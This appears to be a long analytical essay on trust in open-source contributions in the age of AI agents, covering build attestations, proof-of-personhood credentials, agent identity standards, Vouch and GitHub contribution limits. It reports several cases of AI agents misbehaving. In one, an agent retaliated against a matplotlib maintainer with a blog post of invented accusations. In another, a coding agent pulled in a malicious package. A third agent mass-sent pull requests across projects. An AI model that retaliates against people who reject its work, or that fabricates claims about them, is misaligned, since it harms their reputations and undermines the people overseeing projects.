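Several reports wrongly described these packages as having valid attestations at SLSA's stricter level 3. SLSA explained in its reply that npm's built-in provenance meets level 2, and that the platform that built these packages did not provide the isolation that level 3 requires. The attack depended on the lack of that isolation, so a true level 3 platform would have blocked this route. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but anyone can check this claim against the written requirements.

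SLSA does not claim that level 3 would have made the packages safe in general, writing that "a signed artifact is not necessarily a trustworthy one." Attackers who can change the source code can have an isolated platform build whatever they put there. SLSA addresses that problem in a separate set of requirements, the Source Track, which records who made each change and whether the project's review rules were met. It also suggests independent rebuilds from the same source and, more simply, alerts for packages published by failed build runs. The runs that published the malicious TanStack packages had ended in failure, so such an alert could have exposed the attack within minutes.

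Attacks of this kind are still unusual. Santos-Grueiro also reviewed every npm malware advisory from April 2023 to late September 2026 and found 1,654 established packages that attackers had taken over. In 46 of them, or 2.8%, the attackers published through the project's own trusted publisher. The share is low partly because only 289 of the packages had any provenance or trusted publisher before the attack. For the other 1,365, a stolen password or token would usually have been enough. If more projects adopt attestations, attackers will have more reason to attack build systems.

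Attestations would still be useful in that case, because stealing one maintainer's password is generally easier than taking over a well-isolated build. Forcing attackers to take over the build makes forgery harder. How much harder depends on the build system, which the user usually can't see. npm shows users that a package has provenance, but they have to find out separately how isolated the build was.

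### When the known source is a stranger

axios and TanStack were well-known projects, so users had a good idea of where their packages ought to come from. Suppose instead that an AI agent opens a new GitHub account, writes a small library and publishes it with an attestation. A user who checks the attestation learns which repository the package came from, which version of the source went into it and which workflow built it. If the build was sound, she can read that source and know that she is reading the code she will run.

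She doesn't learn who operates the account. Fulcio's certificate identifies a repository and a workflow, which anyone can create. Anyone can also fake the names on the commits, and nothing in the build record shows whether a person or a model wrote the code. The operator could be running a thousand such accounts, each with its own repository and valid attestations.

Having an attestation could even count against such a package. About 26% of random, regularly updated npm packages have one. Suppose honest newcomers have attestations at the same rate, and every attacker adds one because it takes no effort and looks reassuring. The likelihood ratio is then 0.26, so a user who started with 4 to 1 odds that the author is honest should lower them to about even. Attackers are probably not that consistent, but there is no reason to expect a ratio much above 1.

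Solarin and colleagues found that packages with attestations were easier to rebuild from source, mostly because the projects that adopt attestations have tidier build practices and only slightly because of the attestations themselves. Spence's condition suggests that this association between attestations and tidy practices will weaken, because an AI agent can copy a tidy build setup in minutes, and doing so is no harder for a dishonest operator than for an honest one.

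An attestation is more useful once the account has a track record. If the agent's library works well for a year, its users have a reason to trust that repository, and attestations let them confirm that the next release comes from there too. Nobody else can publish under the agent's reputation without gaining access to its repository or build. Provenance can extend a source's reputation to a package only if the source already has one.

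Vanderlee and Carrera mention a case in which North Korean attackers reportedly uploaded malicious packages with cryptocurrency themes, and an AI coding agent helped add one of them to a legitimate trading project. An attestation for that package would have correctly identified the attackers' own repository as its source. The coding agent would have had no expected repository to compare this with, because the package was not supposed to come from any well-known project.

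Evidence about code review has a similar weakness when the project is unknown. A user might require that a second account approve every change, and the Source Track could supply a record of that approval. That requirement would be a serious obstacle to an attacker in an established project with several independent maintainers. But in a project that one operator set up last week, the same AI agent may run both the author's and the reviewer's accounts, and the record of the review would still be accurate.

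## The case for tying accounts and agents to a unique person

One operator can run both the author's and the reviewer's account on a project because a second account is free. If GitHub could enforce a limit of one account per person, the operator would have to find a second person. Proof of personhood is a way to show that an account belongs to a distinct human, ideally without revealing which one. Advocates argue that it becomes more valuable as AI improves, because a model can write any number of patches, reviews and friendly emails but can't supply another human to register.

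Bans would also last longer if each person could register only once, because a banned spammer could not open a second account. At the moment, he can return with a new email address within minutes. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the underground trade in account registrations was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022.

In the earlier example of 800 honest contributors and 200 attackers with ten accounts each, the odds that any given account is honest are 0.4 to 1. A limit of one account per person brings the odds back to 4 to 1 by reducing the number of hostile accounts from 2,000 to 200. A dishonest person can prove that she is a person as easily as an honest one can, so the credential reveals nothing about character, and its likelihood ratio among humans is about 1.

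### Four ways to stop people registering twice

Douceur showed that tests of computing power can't stop a party from registering twice, because it can bring more machines or take the tests one after another. Tying registration to a human body avoids both problems, because everyone has exactly one body and it can't be in two places at once.

In 2008, Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties". People gather in person at the same time, so nobody can attend two gatherings, and each leaves with one credential, without showing a passport or giving a name. Encointer, a cryptocurrency project, has participants meet simultaneously in small groups at randomly chosen places to confirm that the others are there. Anyone who has to work or look after children at that hour misses out, and each group has to trust that the others didn't hand out extra credentials.

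Idena, another cryptocurrency project, moved the idea online. All its participants solve puzzles during the same two minutes, which is too little time for one person to validate several accounts. The method stops working once AI can solve the puzzles, because one person can then run many solvers at once.

Biometric systems measure a feature that stays the same throughout life, such as a fingerprint or iris pattern, and compare it with those of everyone already enrolled. Nearly everybody has these features, but false matches become more likely as more people enroll. Suppose a system wrongly matches two different people once in 100 million comparisons. With 17.9 million people enrolled, it would turn away 16% of honest newcomers as duplicates, and with 8 billion it would turn away practically all of them. At one error in a trillion, those shares fall to about 1 in 56,000 and 0.8%. Researchers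 have questioned whether faces vary enough to tell apart everyone in the world.

An issuer can rely on the state to tell people apart by accepting a passport or a tax number and refusing any that it has seen before. Some national IDs and passports contain a chip with data that the government has signed, so software can check them without relying on a photo, which AI can fake. But a dual citizen may have two passports, and a government can print documents for a thousand people who don't exist.

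Finally, an issuer can rely on social graphs, also called webs of trust. It starts with a few people it has checked in some other way, then accepts anyone whom enough accepted members vouch for. Adler and colleagues think this can be strong evidence that a person exists but weaker evidence that she has only one credential. Her coworkers and her football team may each vouch for her under a different name.

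### How an anonymous credential works

A website could stop double registration by asking everyone for a passport, but it would then hold a copy of everyone's passport. An anonymous credential, an idea that cryptographers first proposed in the 1980s, lets one organisation do the check and others rely on it without learning who the person is. Suppose Lena wants to join a forum that allows one account per person:

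1. Lena shows her passport to an issuer, which could be a government office or a company. The issuer checks that nobody has enrolled with this passport before and records that somebody now has.
2. Lena's phone creates a pair of keys. She keeps the private key, k, and the issuer adds the public key to a list of valid ones.
3. When she joins the forum, her phone computes N = H(k, forum), where H is a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Cryptographers call N a nullifier.
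4. The phone sends the forum N and a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the forum that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is "I hold a private key that matches one of the public keys on the list, and I computed N from that key and this forum's name."
5. The forum checks the proof and looks for N among the values it has already seen. If N is new, Lena gets an account. If it isn't, she already has one.

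If Lena tries to register again, her phone can only produce the same N, because neither her key nor the forum's name has changed. The proof has to cover both halves of the statement, because if she proved only that she held a valid key, she could make up a new N each time and open as many accounts as she liked.

When Lena joins a marketplace, her phone computes H(k, marketplace), which looks unrelated to N. The forum and the marketplace can't tell from these values that they share a customer. The issuer can't tell either, even if it recorded which public key is hers, because computing N requires her private key.

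The forum bans Lena by blocking N. This works only while she has the same key, which may not be long. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates, since these limit the harm when somebody steals or sells a credential. But if Lena gets a new key at each renewal, she also gets a new N, and the forum can't tell that she was banned. The issuer can prevent this by renewing her old key, but it then has to keep a record of whose key it is. Lena might also get a new key by saying that she has lost her phone. Some banned users will get a fresh start this way if the issuer replaces lost keys, but never replacing them would shut out honest people.

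### Several issuers instead of one

Adler and colleagues, a group of 32 from OpenAI, Microsoft, Oxford and elsewhere, use the term "personhood credential" for any credential that meets two requirements: an issuer gives each person at most one, and nobody can trace how they use it, even if issuers and services pool their records. The group doesn't recommend a particular way of checking people. Their proposal assumes that AI can't turn up in person and can't break good cryptography. The second assumption has been less certain since Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement of December 2026.

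The group prefers several issuers to one, because a single issuer could impose its terms on everybody. But with several issuers, people can hold more than one credential. With three issuers, each attacker in the example could open three accounts. If honest contributors still opened one each, there would be 600 hostile accounts and 800 honest ones. The odds that an account was honest would then be 1.3 to 1, which is much worse than 4 to 1 but better than 0.4 to 1. A service can reduce the problem by choosing issuers whose members don't overlap, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents.

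### World ID

The best-known attempt to build such a system is World, formerly Worldcoin, which Sam Altman, Max Novendstern and Alex Blania founded. To register, people look into the Orb, a spherical device that scans the iris. Software turns the scan into a numerical code and checks that nobody with a matching code has already registered. They then get a World ID on their phone, which they can use through zero-knowledge proofs much like Lena's. They can also receive some of the project's cryptocurrency.

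About 17.9 million people had signed up for World by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to company figures in Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). The total is about one person in 450 worldwide. Larger numbers usually include people who have only downloaded the app. In April 2025 World's blockchain account announced 26.1 million World IDs, but only 12.35 million belonged to people who had been to an Orb, according to Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs*. By early 2026 the app had nearly 40 million users and the company had verified over 17 million, according to Biometric Update, a trade publication.

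World's identity app became available in more than 150 countries in October 2026. It now offers three kinds of proof, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*. "Proof of Human", which is meant to show that someone is a unique person, still requires an Orb. "Proof of Presence" needs only a quick check by phone, and "Proof of Attributes" confirms details such as age from government credentials. A site that accepts the phone check therefore shouldn't assume it has limited each person to one account.

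Some large services have begun to use World ID. Tinder is extending a Japanese pilot to the United States so that users can show a real person is behind their profile. *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) also names Zoom and Docusign. World has since launched tools for banks. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes them as combining liveness checks, cryptographic credentials and verification of AI agents.

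By June 2025, however, regulators had investigated World in Germany and Argentina and banned it in Spain and Hong Kong, according to Fortune (2025). The company replied that it stores no personal or biometric data and that the verification information stays on the user's phone. But any system that refuses second registrations has to keep something derived from the first to compare newcomers with. Much depends on whether that information counts as personal data and whether people can have it deleted, since deletion would let them enrol again.

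Yoti, which offers another digital ID app, has had similar difficulty to World. Spain's data protection agency fined it €950,000 over biometrics. Rijo (2026) reports in *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* that Yoti planned to halt the app in Spain on September 10, 2026. Existing users could keep the app but would get no updates, and an appeal to a national court could bring it back. However, Adler and colleagues noted in 2024 that several earlier restrictions on World had already ended.

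### Counting a person's agents as one

Since an AI agent has no body to check, *Toward Web 4.0* suggests that agents may need another notion of uniqueness, perhaps based on a fingerprint of the model, a statement from the operator or a deposit. It is simpler to count the people the agents act for. If each of Lena's agents presents a proof derived from her credential, the forum receives the same N from all of them, so a hundred agents share one person's allowance.

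Tying each agent to a unique person would make some old tricks harder. Adler and colleagues describe a buyer on an auction site who makes several low offers under different names to convince the seller that the item is worth little. If every agent on the site had to present a nullifier, the seller would see that all the offers came from one person, though not who that person was.

In March 2026, World launched AgentKit, a toolkit that lets verified people delegate their World ID to an agent. It works with x402, the payment system behind the transactions that Anduin analyses. In *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, Snow (2026) remarked that a company founded to protect humans from bots was now helping bots to borrow a person's humanity. World answers that websites unable to tell whose agent is visiting will block agents, as Amazon did with one called Muse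 shortly after its launch.

In June, World tested the system by selling 500 hats, with a limit of one per verified human. Agents found the shop, applied a discount and completed the orders, and buyers in four countries bought all 500. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that having extra agents did not entitle anyone to extra hats. The test showed that the whole process works, but few people would go to much trouble to get a second hat. Concert tickets would be a better test, because touts could make enough money to pay other people to use their credentials.

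A service may also want to know what an agent has permission to do. *AESP* (2026), a proposed set of rules for agents that spend money, has the principal sign a certificate for each agent. It contains:

- the agent's identifier and public key, and the principal's public key
- what the agent may do, such as pay or negotiate
- a hash of the principal's detailed policy
- the most the agent may spend in one transaction without asking
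- the dates on which the certificate was created and will expire

A shop that receives this certificate checks the principal's signature, the expiry date and whether the agent's permissions cover the requested action. It must also already trust the principal's key. The certificate doesn't show that the key belongs to a distinct human, and one person can create a thousand principals as easily as a thousand agents. To count people, the shop also needs a proof of personhood for the principal.

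Large companies have mostly started with protocols for giving agents permission to pay, which *Provable Authority* (2026) summarises. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's consent in a signed mandate and uses a hash to bind it to the contents of the purchase, so nobody can use consent for a pair of shoes to buy a television. OpenAI and Stripe have standardised how agents check out, and Visa's protocol lets merchants authenticate the agents that visit them.

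*Provable Authority* addresses a problem that arises when a principal has several agents. Suppose two agents share a budget of $100 and each wants to spend $60. If both check the budget at the same moment, both find enough money and they overspend. Under the proposed protocol, the first request reserves its $60 before permission to pay is issued, so the second request fails. Each permission can be used only once.

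More general standards are still at an early stage. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that MCP, a common way to connect agents to tools and data, added support for the login standard OAuth 2.1 in January 2026. The review also describes credentials that bind an agent to its human or organisational owner and leave an auditable chain back to a person. IETF's *Agent Identity Architecture* (2026) aimed to provide a consistent way to tell whether an agent is legitimate and within its authority, but it was only a draft, due to expire on October 3, 2026.

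Most agents still log in with a secret that anyone who copies it can use. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keys that cannot leave the hardware that stores them, mandates that a human signs, and a record linking every action to the person who authorised it. The hardware matters because an attacker may be able to talk an agent into revealing a secret it can read.

Designs differ in who can count a person's agents. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese design in which a verified person registers each agent's public key with a central body. The agent then receives a credential showing that it has a verified principal, without identifying that person. A service that sees only this credential can't tell whether two agents share a principal, but the central body can link all of a person's agents into one profile under a pseudonym. Lena's nullifiers instead let each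 service count her agents, while the issuer sees nothing.

Tying accounts and agents to unique people leaves open how to count companies. A firm with 500 employees may have good reasons to run 5,000 agents, but it can't enroll with an iris scan as a person can. It could use an employee's credential, but that person would then lose her own allowance and take the blame for the firm's agents. A register of companies would avoid this, though an attacker can set up shell companies, usually for less than it costs to recruit the same number of people.

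### Who runs the list and who is missing from it

Critics of these systems worry most about the issuer, which decides who gets a credential. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents or keep the necessary hardware out of the country. An issuer may also have its own interests. World's foundation raised $52 million in July 2026 by selling its cryptocurrency, and Adler and colleagues warn that such tokens create complicated financial relationships between issuers and the people they enrol. Axios reports that analysts have called World's programme "problematic on many levels" because of concerns about its security and governance.

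Supporters reply that the mathematics prevents the surveillance people fear most, because an issuer cannot track where a credential is used online. This is a good answer for the credential itself, but websites can still recognise visitors by their browsers, and a dishonest site can still ask users to upload a passport "to renew" their credential. People who suspect they can be traced may also keep quiet, whatever the proofs guarantee.

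The same mathematics makes a corrupt issuer harder to catch. Suppose an issuer secretly adds 1,000 invented people to its list of public keys. Whoever holds the private keys can open 1,000 accounts on every service that trusts this issuer. The services can't tell that these accounts are false, because the proofs conceal which key each account uses. Outside audits of enrolment may catch the fraud, and if there are several issuers, a service can drop one it no longer trusts.

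Exclusion is a more immediate problem. According to figures cited by Adler and colleagues, about 850 million people have no official identity document, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees often have trouble obtaining or keeping documents. An iris scan doesn't require documents, but people must be able to reach an Orb, and both methods generally assume a working phone. If a quarter of the honest contributors in the example couldn't get a credential, the project would shut out 200 honest people and be left with 600 honest accounts and 200 hostile ones, odds of 3 to 1.

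Several issuers with different methods would reduce this number. Services could also keep the credential optional and use it only for extra privileges. But an optional credential may not stay optional, because its absence looks suspicious once most honest people have one. Adler and colleagues expect this to happen with AI agents, since people with trustworthy agents have good reason to verify them. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* says that no Chinese law requires people to register their agents, but that the pressure to do so will grow as more services demand proof.

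For people who can get a credential, though, it is one of the few signals that doesn't favour long-time users. A student who joined GitHub this morning can prove that she is one person just as well as a developer with a sixteen-year-old account can.

### What a verified person can still do

A verified person can still lie, or have an AI model lie for them. Adler and colleagues give the example of a catfisher, someone who courts people on a dating site under a false persona, and who gives an AI agent control of his one verified account. The site may forbid this, but it will struggle to notice if he hands over the account after registering. They reply that one false profile does less damage than a hundred, and that the site can keep him out once it catches him. That is a fair defence against fraud that depends on having many accounts, but it is little help against someone who needs to succeed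 only once, with one account.

Lasting bans also make mistakes more serious. Someone who breaks a rule by accident, or is misjudged by a moderator, can no longer just open a new account. A service that uses personhood credentials therefore needs clearer rules and a better appeals process than one whose bans anybody can evade.

A limit on accounts doesn't limit what each account posts. The AI agent Kai Gritun sent all its pull requests, to dozens of projects, from a single account. GitHub could use a credential to cap how many pull requests each person's agents make in a week. But if every project ran its own check, each would see a different nullifier with one or two pull requests, which wouldn't look unusual, and a ban from one project wouldn't carry over to the others.

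A good record wouldn't carry over either. If Lena has been honest on the forum for ten years, the marketplace can tell only that she is a person who hasn't registered there before. She can prove that both accounts are hers, but then the two services will know they are dealing with the same person.

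## The case for vouching and restricted entry

Lena's good record could help her in the marketplace if somebody there already knew her and vouched for her. Vouching is an existing member's explicit statement that a newcomer can be trusted. Some software maintainers now want it to be the normal way into a project. They would turn strangers away unless someone they know vouches for them.

The argument for vouching and restricted entry starts with reviewers' time. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* points out that AI can write a pull request in seconds, but a person still takes about as long as ever to review one. Developers merged about 25 million pull requests across GitHub in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million a month. Those figures exclude rejected pull requests, which maintainers also have to read.

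An attacker who can generate a thousand convincing profiles overnight still needs maintainers who have dealt with him to vouch for them. Each vouch is a decision by a particular person, who has limited time and will have to work with whoever gets in.

### Vouch

In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a system that his terminal program, Ghostty, uses. He argued that AI had removed the natural barrier that had let open-source projects trust people by default.

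The heart of the system is a text file with one username per line, as Hashimoto explains in *Vouch* (2026). A minus sign before a name means that the project has denounced that person. Suppose Lena wants to send a fix to a project that uses Vouch and has never heard of her:

1. She opens a pull request. A program runs automatically and looks for her name in the file.
2. Her name isn't there, so the program closes the pull request.
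3. She opens an issue, a public discussion thread on the project's page, and explains what she would like to change.
4. A maintainer who likes the idea replies "vouch", and the program adds her name to the file.
5. She reopens her pull request, and this time the program leaves it open.

If a contributor turns out to be a nuisance, a maintainer can write "denounce" and give a reason. By default, only people with certain roles in the project can vouch for or denounce someone. A project can also name its vouchers in a separate file.

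This restriction makes Vouch safer than the vouching Douceur analysed, in which every accepted identity could vouch for others, so a few attackers could bring in any number of fakes. A contributor admitted through Vouch can't let in anyone else unless the project gives her that power, so admitting a thousand Sybil identities takes a thousand decisions by maintainers. But each decision needs only one maintainer, and an attacker can look for the maintainer most willing to approve newcomers.

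Projects can also admit everyone except people they have denounced. This is far weaker, because a denounced spammer can return with a new account. Hashimoto leaves the choice of policy to each project, and Willison quotes him as saying "I'm not the value police for the world".

Projects can also read each other's lists, so that Lena doesn't have to introduce herself to each one, but this spreads mistakes as well as good judgements. If ten projects accept each other's lists, an attacker has to persuade only the most careless of them, and an unfair denunciation can shut an honest person out of all ten. A shared list passes on trust in full, unlike trust scores based on maximum flow, which limit how much trust passes through each link.

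*A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, by rosslazer, describes a program that collects these files from across GitHub and scores each user, giving more weight to vouches from projects with many stars. The plan is to let projects use the scores to approve contributors automatically. But an attacker could set up a project, buy stars for it and vouch for his own accounts, so he could mass-produce these scores too.

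### GitHub's limits on pull requests

GitHub gave maintainers several ways to restrict entry in 2026:

- In February, GitHub let projects turn off pull requests altogether or accept them only from collaborators, who can already change the code.
- In June, GitHub let projects cap the number of pull requests that anyone else can have open at once. Maintainers can exempt people they trust.
- Later that month, GitHub let projects restrict new issues to collaborators as well.
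- In August, GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) extended the caps to all of an organisation's projects at once.

Pull requests by a user's AI agent count towards the user's own cap. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project that builds AI agents, told GitHub that the cap had made his team want to review pull requests again.

A cap on open pull requests doesn't limit how many a person sends over time, since each one a maintainer closes makes room for another. The cap also applies to each project separately. The AI agent Kai Gritun spread its pull requests so widely that even a cap of one per project would have affected few of them. GitHub acknowledges this gap and is exploring limits that work across projects.

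GitHub also plans to exempt some contributors from the cap automatically, for example those with an old account or an earlier merge in the same project. The merge is better evidence because the project's own maintainers approved it, while an old account may now belong to someone else.

All these settings are optional, partly because they can be especially hard on first-time contributors acting in good faith, as GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) acknowledges. They also may not stop the most dangerous contributors. Chiang argues in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (2026) that such limits deal with volume but don't solve the problem of trust. The malicious releases of XZ Utils and of Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading piece of malware, came from accounts already trusted in their projects.

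### curl and ESLint stop paying strangers

Some projects still accept contributions from anyone but have stopped paying for them. curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a bug bounty that paid people for reporting security flaws. It started in April 2019 and led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg.

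Stenberg estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 were legitimate. He complained that the worthless ones took "a serious mental toll" and were sometimes slow to debunk. curl ended the bounty on January 31, 2026. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* reports that curl later resumed taking submissions through the bug-reporting service HackerOne, but without rewards, to give people less reason to send automated junk.

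By April, almost all the reports curl received involved AI, but very few were junk. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that 15% to 16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, although people were sending about twice as many reports as in 2025. If fewer than 5% were genuine before, curl was now receiving at least six times as many genuine reports.

When somebody asked Stenberg what he had changed, he replied, posting as bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Developers from more than two dozen other projects told him they had noticed the same trend, which suggests that better AI tools caused most of it. Ending the rewards may also have helped.

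A rule against strangers would have kept many of these reports out. Stenberg says in a later post that curl cannot ignore vulnerability reports, partly because some of its developers must by contract provide customers with secure releases. A report of a real security hole is worth reading whoever sent it. He now has difficulty handling the number of good reports.

ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, used to pay outsiders for any kind of useful contribution. It paid them $51,180 between 2022 and 2025, almost half of it in 2025. ESLint's *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026) attributes the decision to stop to AI-generated pull requests, which had made it harder to keep the money for human contributors, and not to the growing cost. The payments had attracted people who came back and eventually joined the team, so ESLint has lost a way of turning strangers into trusted colleagues.

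Ending a reward makes low-effort submissions less profitable without shutting anybody out. It does nothing about people who want a merge for their CV.

### What maintainers call slop

Maintainers use "AI slop" for low-quality or low-value AI-generated contributions. For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled with words such as "slop" or "AI spam". They found 1,959, all opened by the end of July 2026. Raskin checked these by hand and removed 173 false matches, such as those from projects where "slop" meant something else, which left 1,786.

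The earliest dates from July 2024. The monthly count rose from 13 in September 2025 to 62 in January 2026 and peaked at 342 in May, followed by 327 in June and 335 in July. Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786 and usually closed the rest quickly, after a median of about six and a half hours.

Contributors disclosed their AI use upfront in 13.9% of cases, and only after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%. These rates may not represent AI users in general, because someone who disclosed it and did good work would probably not be in the sample.

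It's less clear how often maintainers explained themselves. Raskin and colleagues write that most of the pull requests got no reason, but their detailed count lists only 439 of 1,779, about a quarter, as having none. That count may be incomplete, because its entries add up to 1,760, fewer than the number of pull requests, even though one pull request can have several entries. Two projects, Hugging Face's transformers and Pallets' click, accounted for 339 of the 439 and for 42% of the whole sample.

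When maintainers gave a reason, the most common was that the contributor had broken the project's AI policy (141 cases). In 117 cases, the reason was simply that the work looked AI-generated.

Some of those 117 contributors may have written every line themselves. In the experiment by Meng and colleagues, people spotted AI-written product reviews no better than chance. Code may be easier to judge, but Raskin and colleagues didn't check whether the maintainers were right. They say maintainers may have confused AI output with the work of inexperienced people. Contributors protested in only 4.1% of cases, some by denying they had used AI and others by insulting the maintainers. The low rate doesn't show that the other rejections were deserved, because a newcomer who is unfairly rejected may just leave.

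Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any such pull requests. Other projects may use different words for them or close them without a label, so this count is a minimum. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a much higher figure from a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, who estimated that about one in four pull requests was low quality or AI-generated. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, and maintainers there worried most about burnout.

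These are estimates by a small group, and "low quality or AI-generated" includes good code that an AI model wrote. The survey is more useful on how projects respond. About a third have a formal policy that allows AI-assisted work, and one in ten bans it. Maintainers without rules read the code themselves or trust contributors they know, which is an informal kind of vouching, and about a quarter do no checks. Most maintainers agreed that AI makes it easier for newcomers to take part, but more than half said it had not improved trust in their community.

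### A maintainer under attack

People who decide what a project accepts may also have to deal with angry people, and now with AI agents. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed an AI agent's pull request because the project accepts new code only if it involves a human who can show that they understand it. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, attacked him in a blog post in February 2026. It looked through his past contributions, accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, and presented invented details as fact. According to Axios, it apologised the next day.

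In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), Shambaugh raises the possibility that a future employer will ask an AI model to review his job application, and that the model will find the agent's post and treat it as true. The agent needed almost no effort to damage a reputation he had built through years of unpaid work. The person who ran the agent later came forward.

Vouch gives maintainers some protection because a program closes the pull request before any of them looks at it. But maintainers denounce people in public comments, and a hostile agent can easily find out who wrote them.

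### Why newcomers pay for free names

People on the internet distrusted newcomers long before AI could write code. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked how well people can cooperate when anyone can freely abandon a name with a bad reputation and take a new one.

In the model, members of a large group are paired at random in each period. The two people in each pair decide at the same time whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, they get 1 each, and if both cheat, they get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. At the end of each period, a share α of the group leaves for good and the same number of newcomers arrive. Everybody can see what each name has done before, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from an old member with a new name.

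With permanent names, the group can follow this rule: cooperate with everyone except people who broke the rule last period. A cheat gains 1 now, but if he is still there next period, his partner cheats him in return and he loses 2. The chance that he is still there is 1 − α, so cheating leaves him worse off on average if 2(1 − α) > 1. Everybody therefore cooperates as long as fewer than half the members leave in each period.

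When people can change names freely, cheaters can escape punishment by returning as apparently innocent newcomers. In theory, the group could deter cheating by threatening to stop cooperating forever as soon as anyone cheats, but one malicious member or one accidental mistake would then end cooperation for everyone.

What does work is making a new name unpleasant to have. Under the rule that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", veterans sometimes cheat newcomers, and newcomers have to put up with it. Let q be the probability that dues apply in a given period. Someone who cheats and comes back under a new name then faces one of two losses in the next period:

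- With probability 1 − α he meets a veteran. If dues apply, he gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2.
- With probability α he meets another newcomer. If dues apply, he gets 1, but under his old name he would have collected dues and got 2, so he loses 1.

He suffers these losses only if he hasn't left, so the dues deter him when

(1 − α) × q × [2(1 − α) + α] ≥ 1

which means that q must be at least 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)].

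If 10% of the group leaves in each period, q is about 58%. A newcomer can then expect a payoff of −0.05 in her first period, compared with 1 in a trusting group. She later recovers about 0.06 per period by collecting dues from others. The average newcomer stays for ten periods and ends up about 0.53 worse off, out of a possible 10.

That is a small loss for the group, but it falls mainly on people who don't stay. Someone who leaves after one period gets 1.05 less than she would have in a trusting group, and would have done slightly better by never joining. A member needs about 18 periods as a veteran to recover the dues.

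Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes. A veteran must always expect to gain more than a newcomer, or he will cheat and start again. The least wasteful way to ensure this is to give veterans part of what newcomers lose. Starting newcomers on small, low-risk deals wastes more because nobody receives what they lose. Punishing newcomers only after somebody has cheated doesn't help, because in a large group somebody makes a mistake in almost every period.

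An entry fee for each new name would let veterans treat newcomers well, but a fee high enough to deter rich members from cheating can exclude poor ones. Suppose rich members care about money a hundredth as much as poor members do. If 10% of members leave each period, a fee F deters a rich member from cheating only if 0.9 × 0.01 × F ≥ 1, so F must be at least about 111. A poor member expects to gain only 10 from belonging to the group, so she would not pay it.

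Friedman and Resnick preferred to offer everyone one irreplaceable pseudonym per community. As with Lena's anonymous credential, an intermediary would certify the pseudonym without learning which one it was. They compared this to signing the outside of a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. People could still use ordinary pseudonyms, but others would distrust anyone who did. A cheat could not replace a trusted pseudonym, so veterans would no longer need to mistreat newcomers.

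### First-time contributors now

In the model's terms, a GitHub account is a free name and an automatic rejection is a form of dues. These dues are more wasteful than the model's. In the model, veterans gain part of what the newcomer loses, but a project that closes Lena's pull request unread loses her fix too. Newcomers could instead start with useful work, such as sorting bug reports. GitHub would like to make such work more visible as a sign of trust.

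Unfortunately, AI agents can sort bug reports too. Dues discourage cheating only if they are a burden to the cheat, and a task that takes Lena an evening may cost the operator of an agent a few cents. A waiting period isn't much better, because the operator can have a thousand accounts waiting at once. It is harder for him to get a maintainer's personal attention for each account, which is a good reason to prefer vouching to longer lists of chores.

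First-time contributors may already be at a disadvantage. According to Raskin and colleagues, Afroz and colleagues studied 294 projects and found that merge rates fell overall, and that one-time contributors' rates fell relative to everyone else's. This may reflect both distrust and worse work.

Supporters of vouching reply that it takes an honest newcomer little effort. She writes a few sentences, waits for an answer and never has to do it again in that project. This is true for someone who will contribute for years, but for someone who has noticed one small mistake, the introduction may take longer than the fix, and she may decide not to bother. If she goes ahead, she is like the member who leaves after one period: she meets the entry requirement and gets nothing back.

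The introduction also has the same weakness as cover letters on Freelancer.com, because AI can write a good one for anybody. A maintainer who vouches for everyone with a good introduction will let in many agents, but vouching only for people she already knows will keep out most honest beginners along with the agents. Asking a few questions about the proposed change is a middle option, though an agent may be able to answer those too.

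Even an unreliable filter can save time, since an introduction is quicker to read than code. How much it saves depends on the share of contributions that are bad. Suppose 100 strangers each want to send one pull request, a review takes half an hour and reading an introduction takes three minutes. Suppose also that asking for introductions deters 20% of the good contributors, and that maintainers then turn down 80% of the bad ones. The table compares a queue in which a quarter of the contributions are bad with one in which 95% are, roughly the proportion among curl's security reports in 2025.

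| | 25% bad | 95% bad |
|---|---|---|
| Hours needed to review everything | 50 | 50 |
| Hours needed with introductions | 37 | 16 |
| Good contributions lost | 15 | 1 |
| Hours saved per good contribution lost | 0.9 | 34 |

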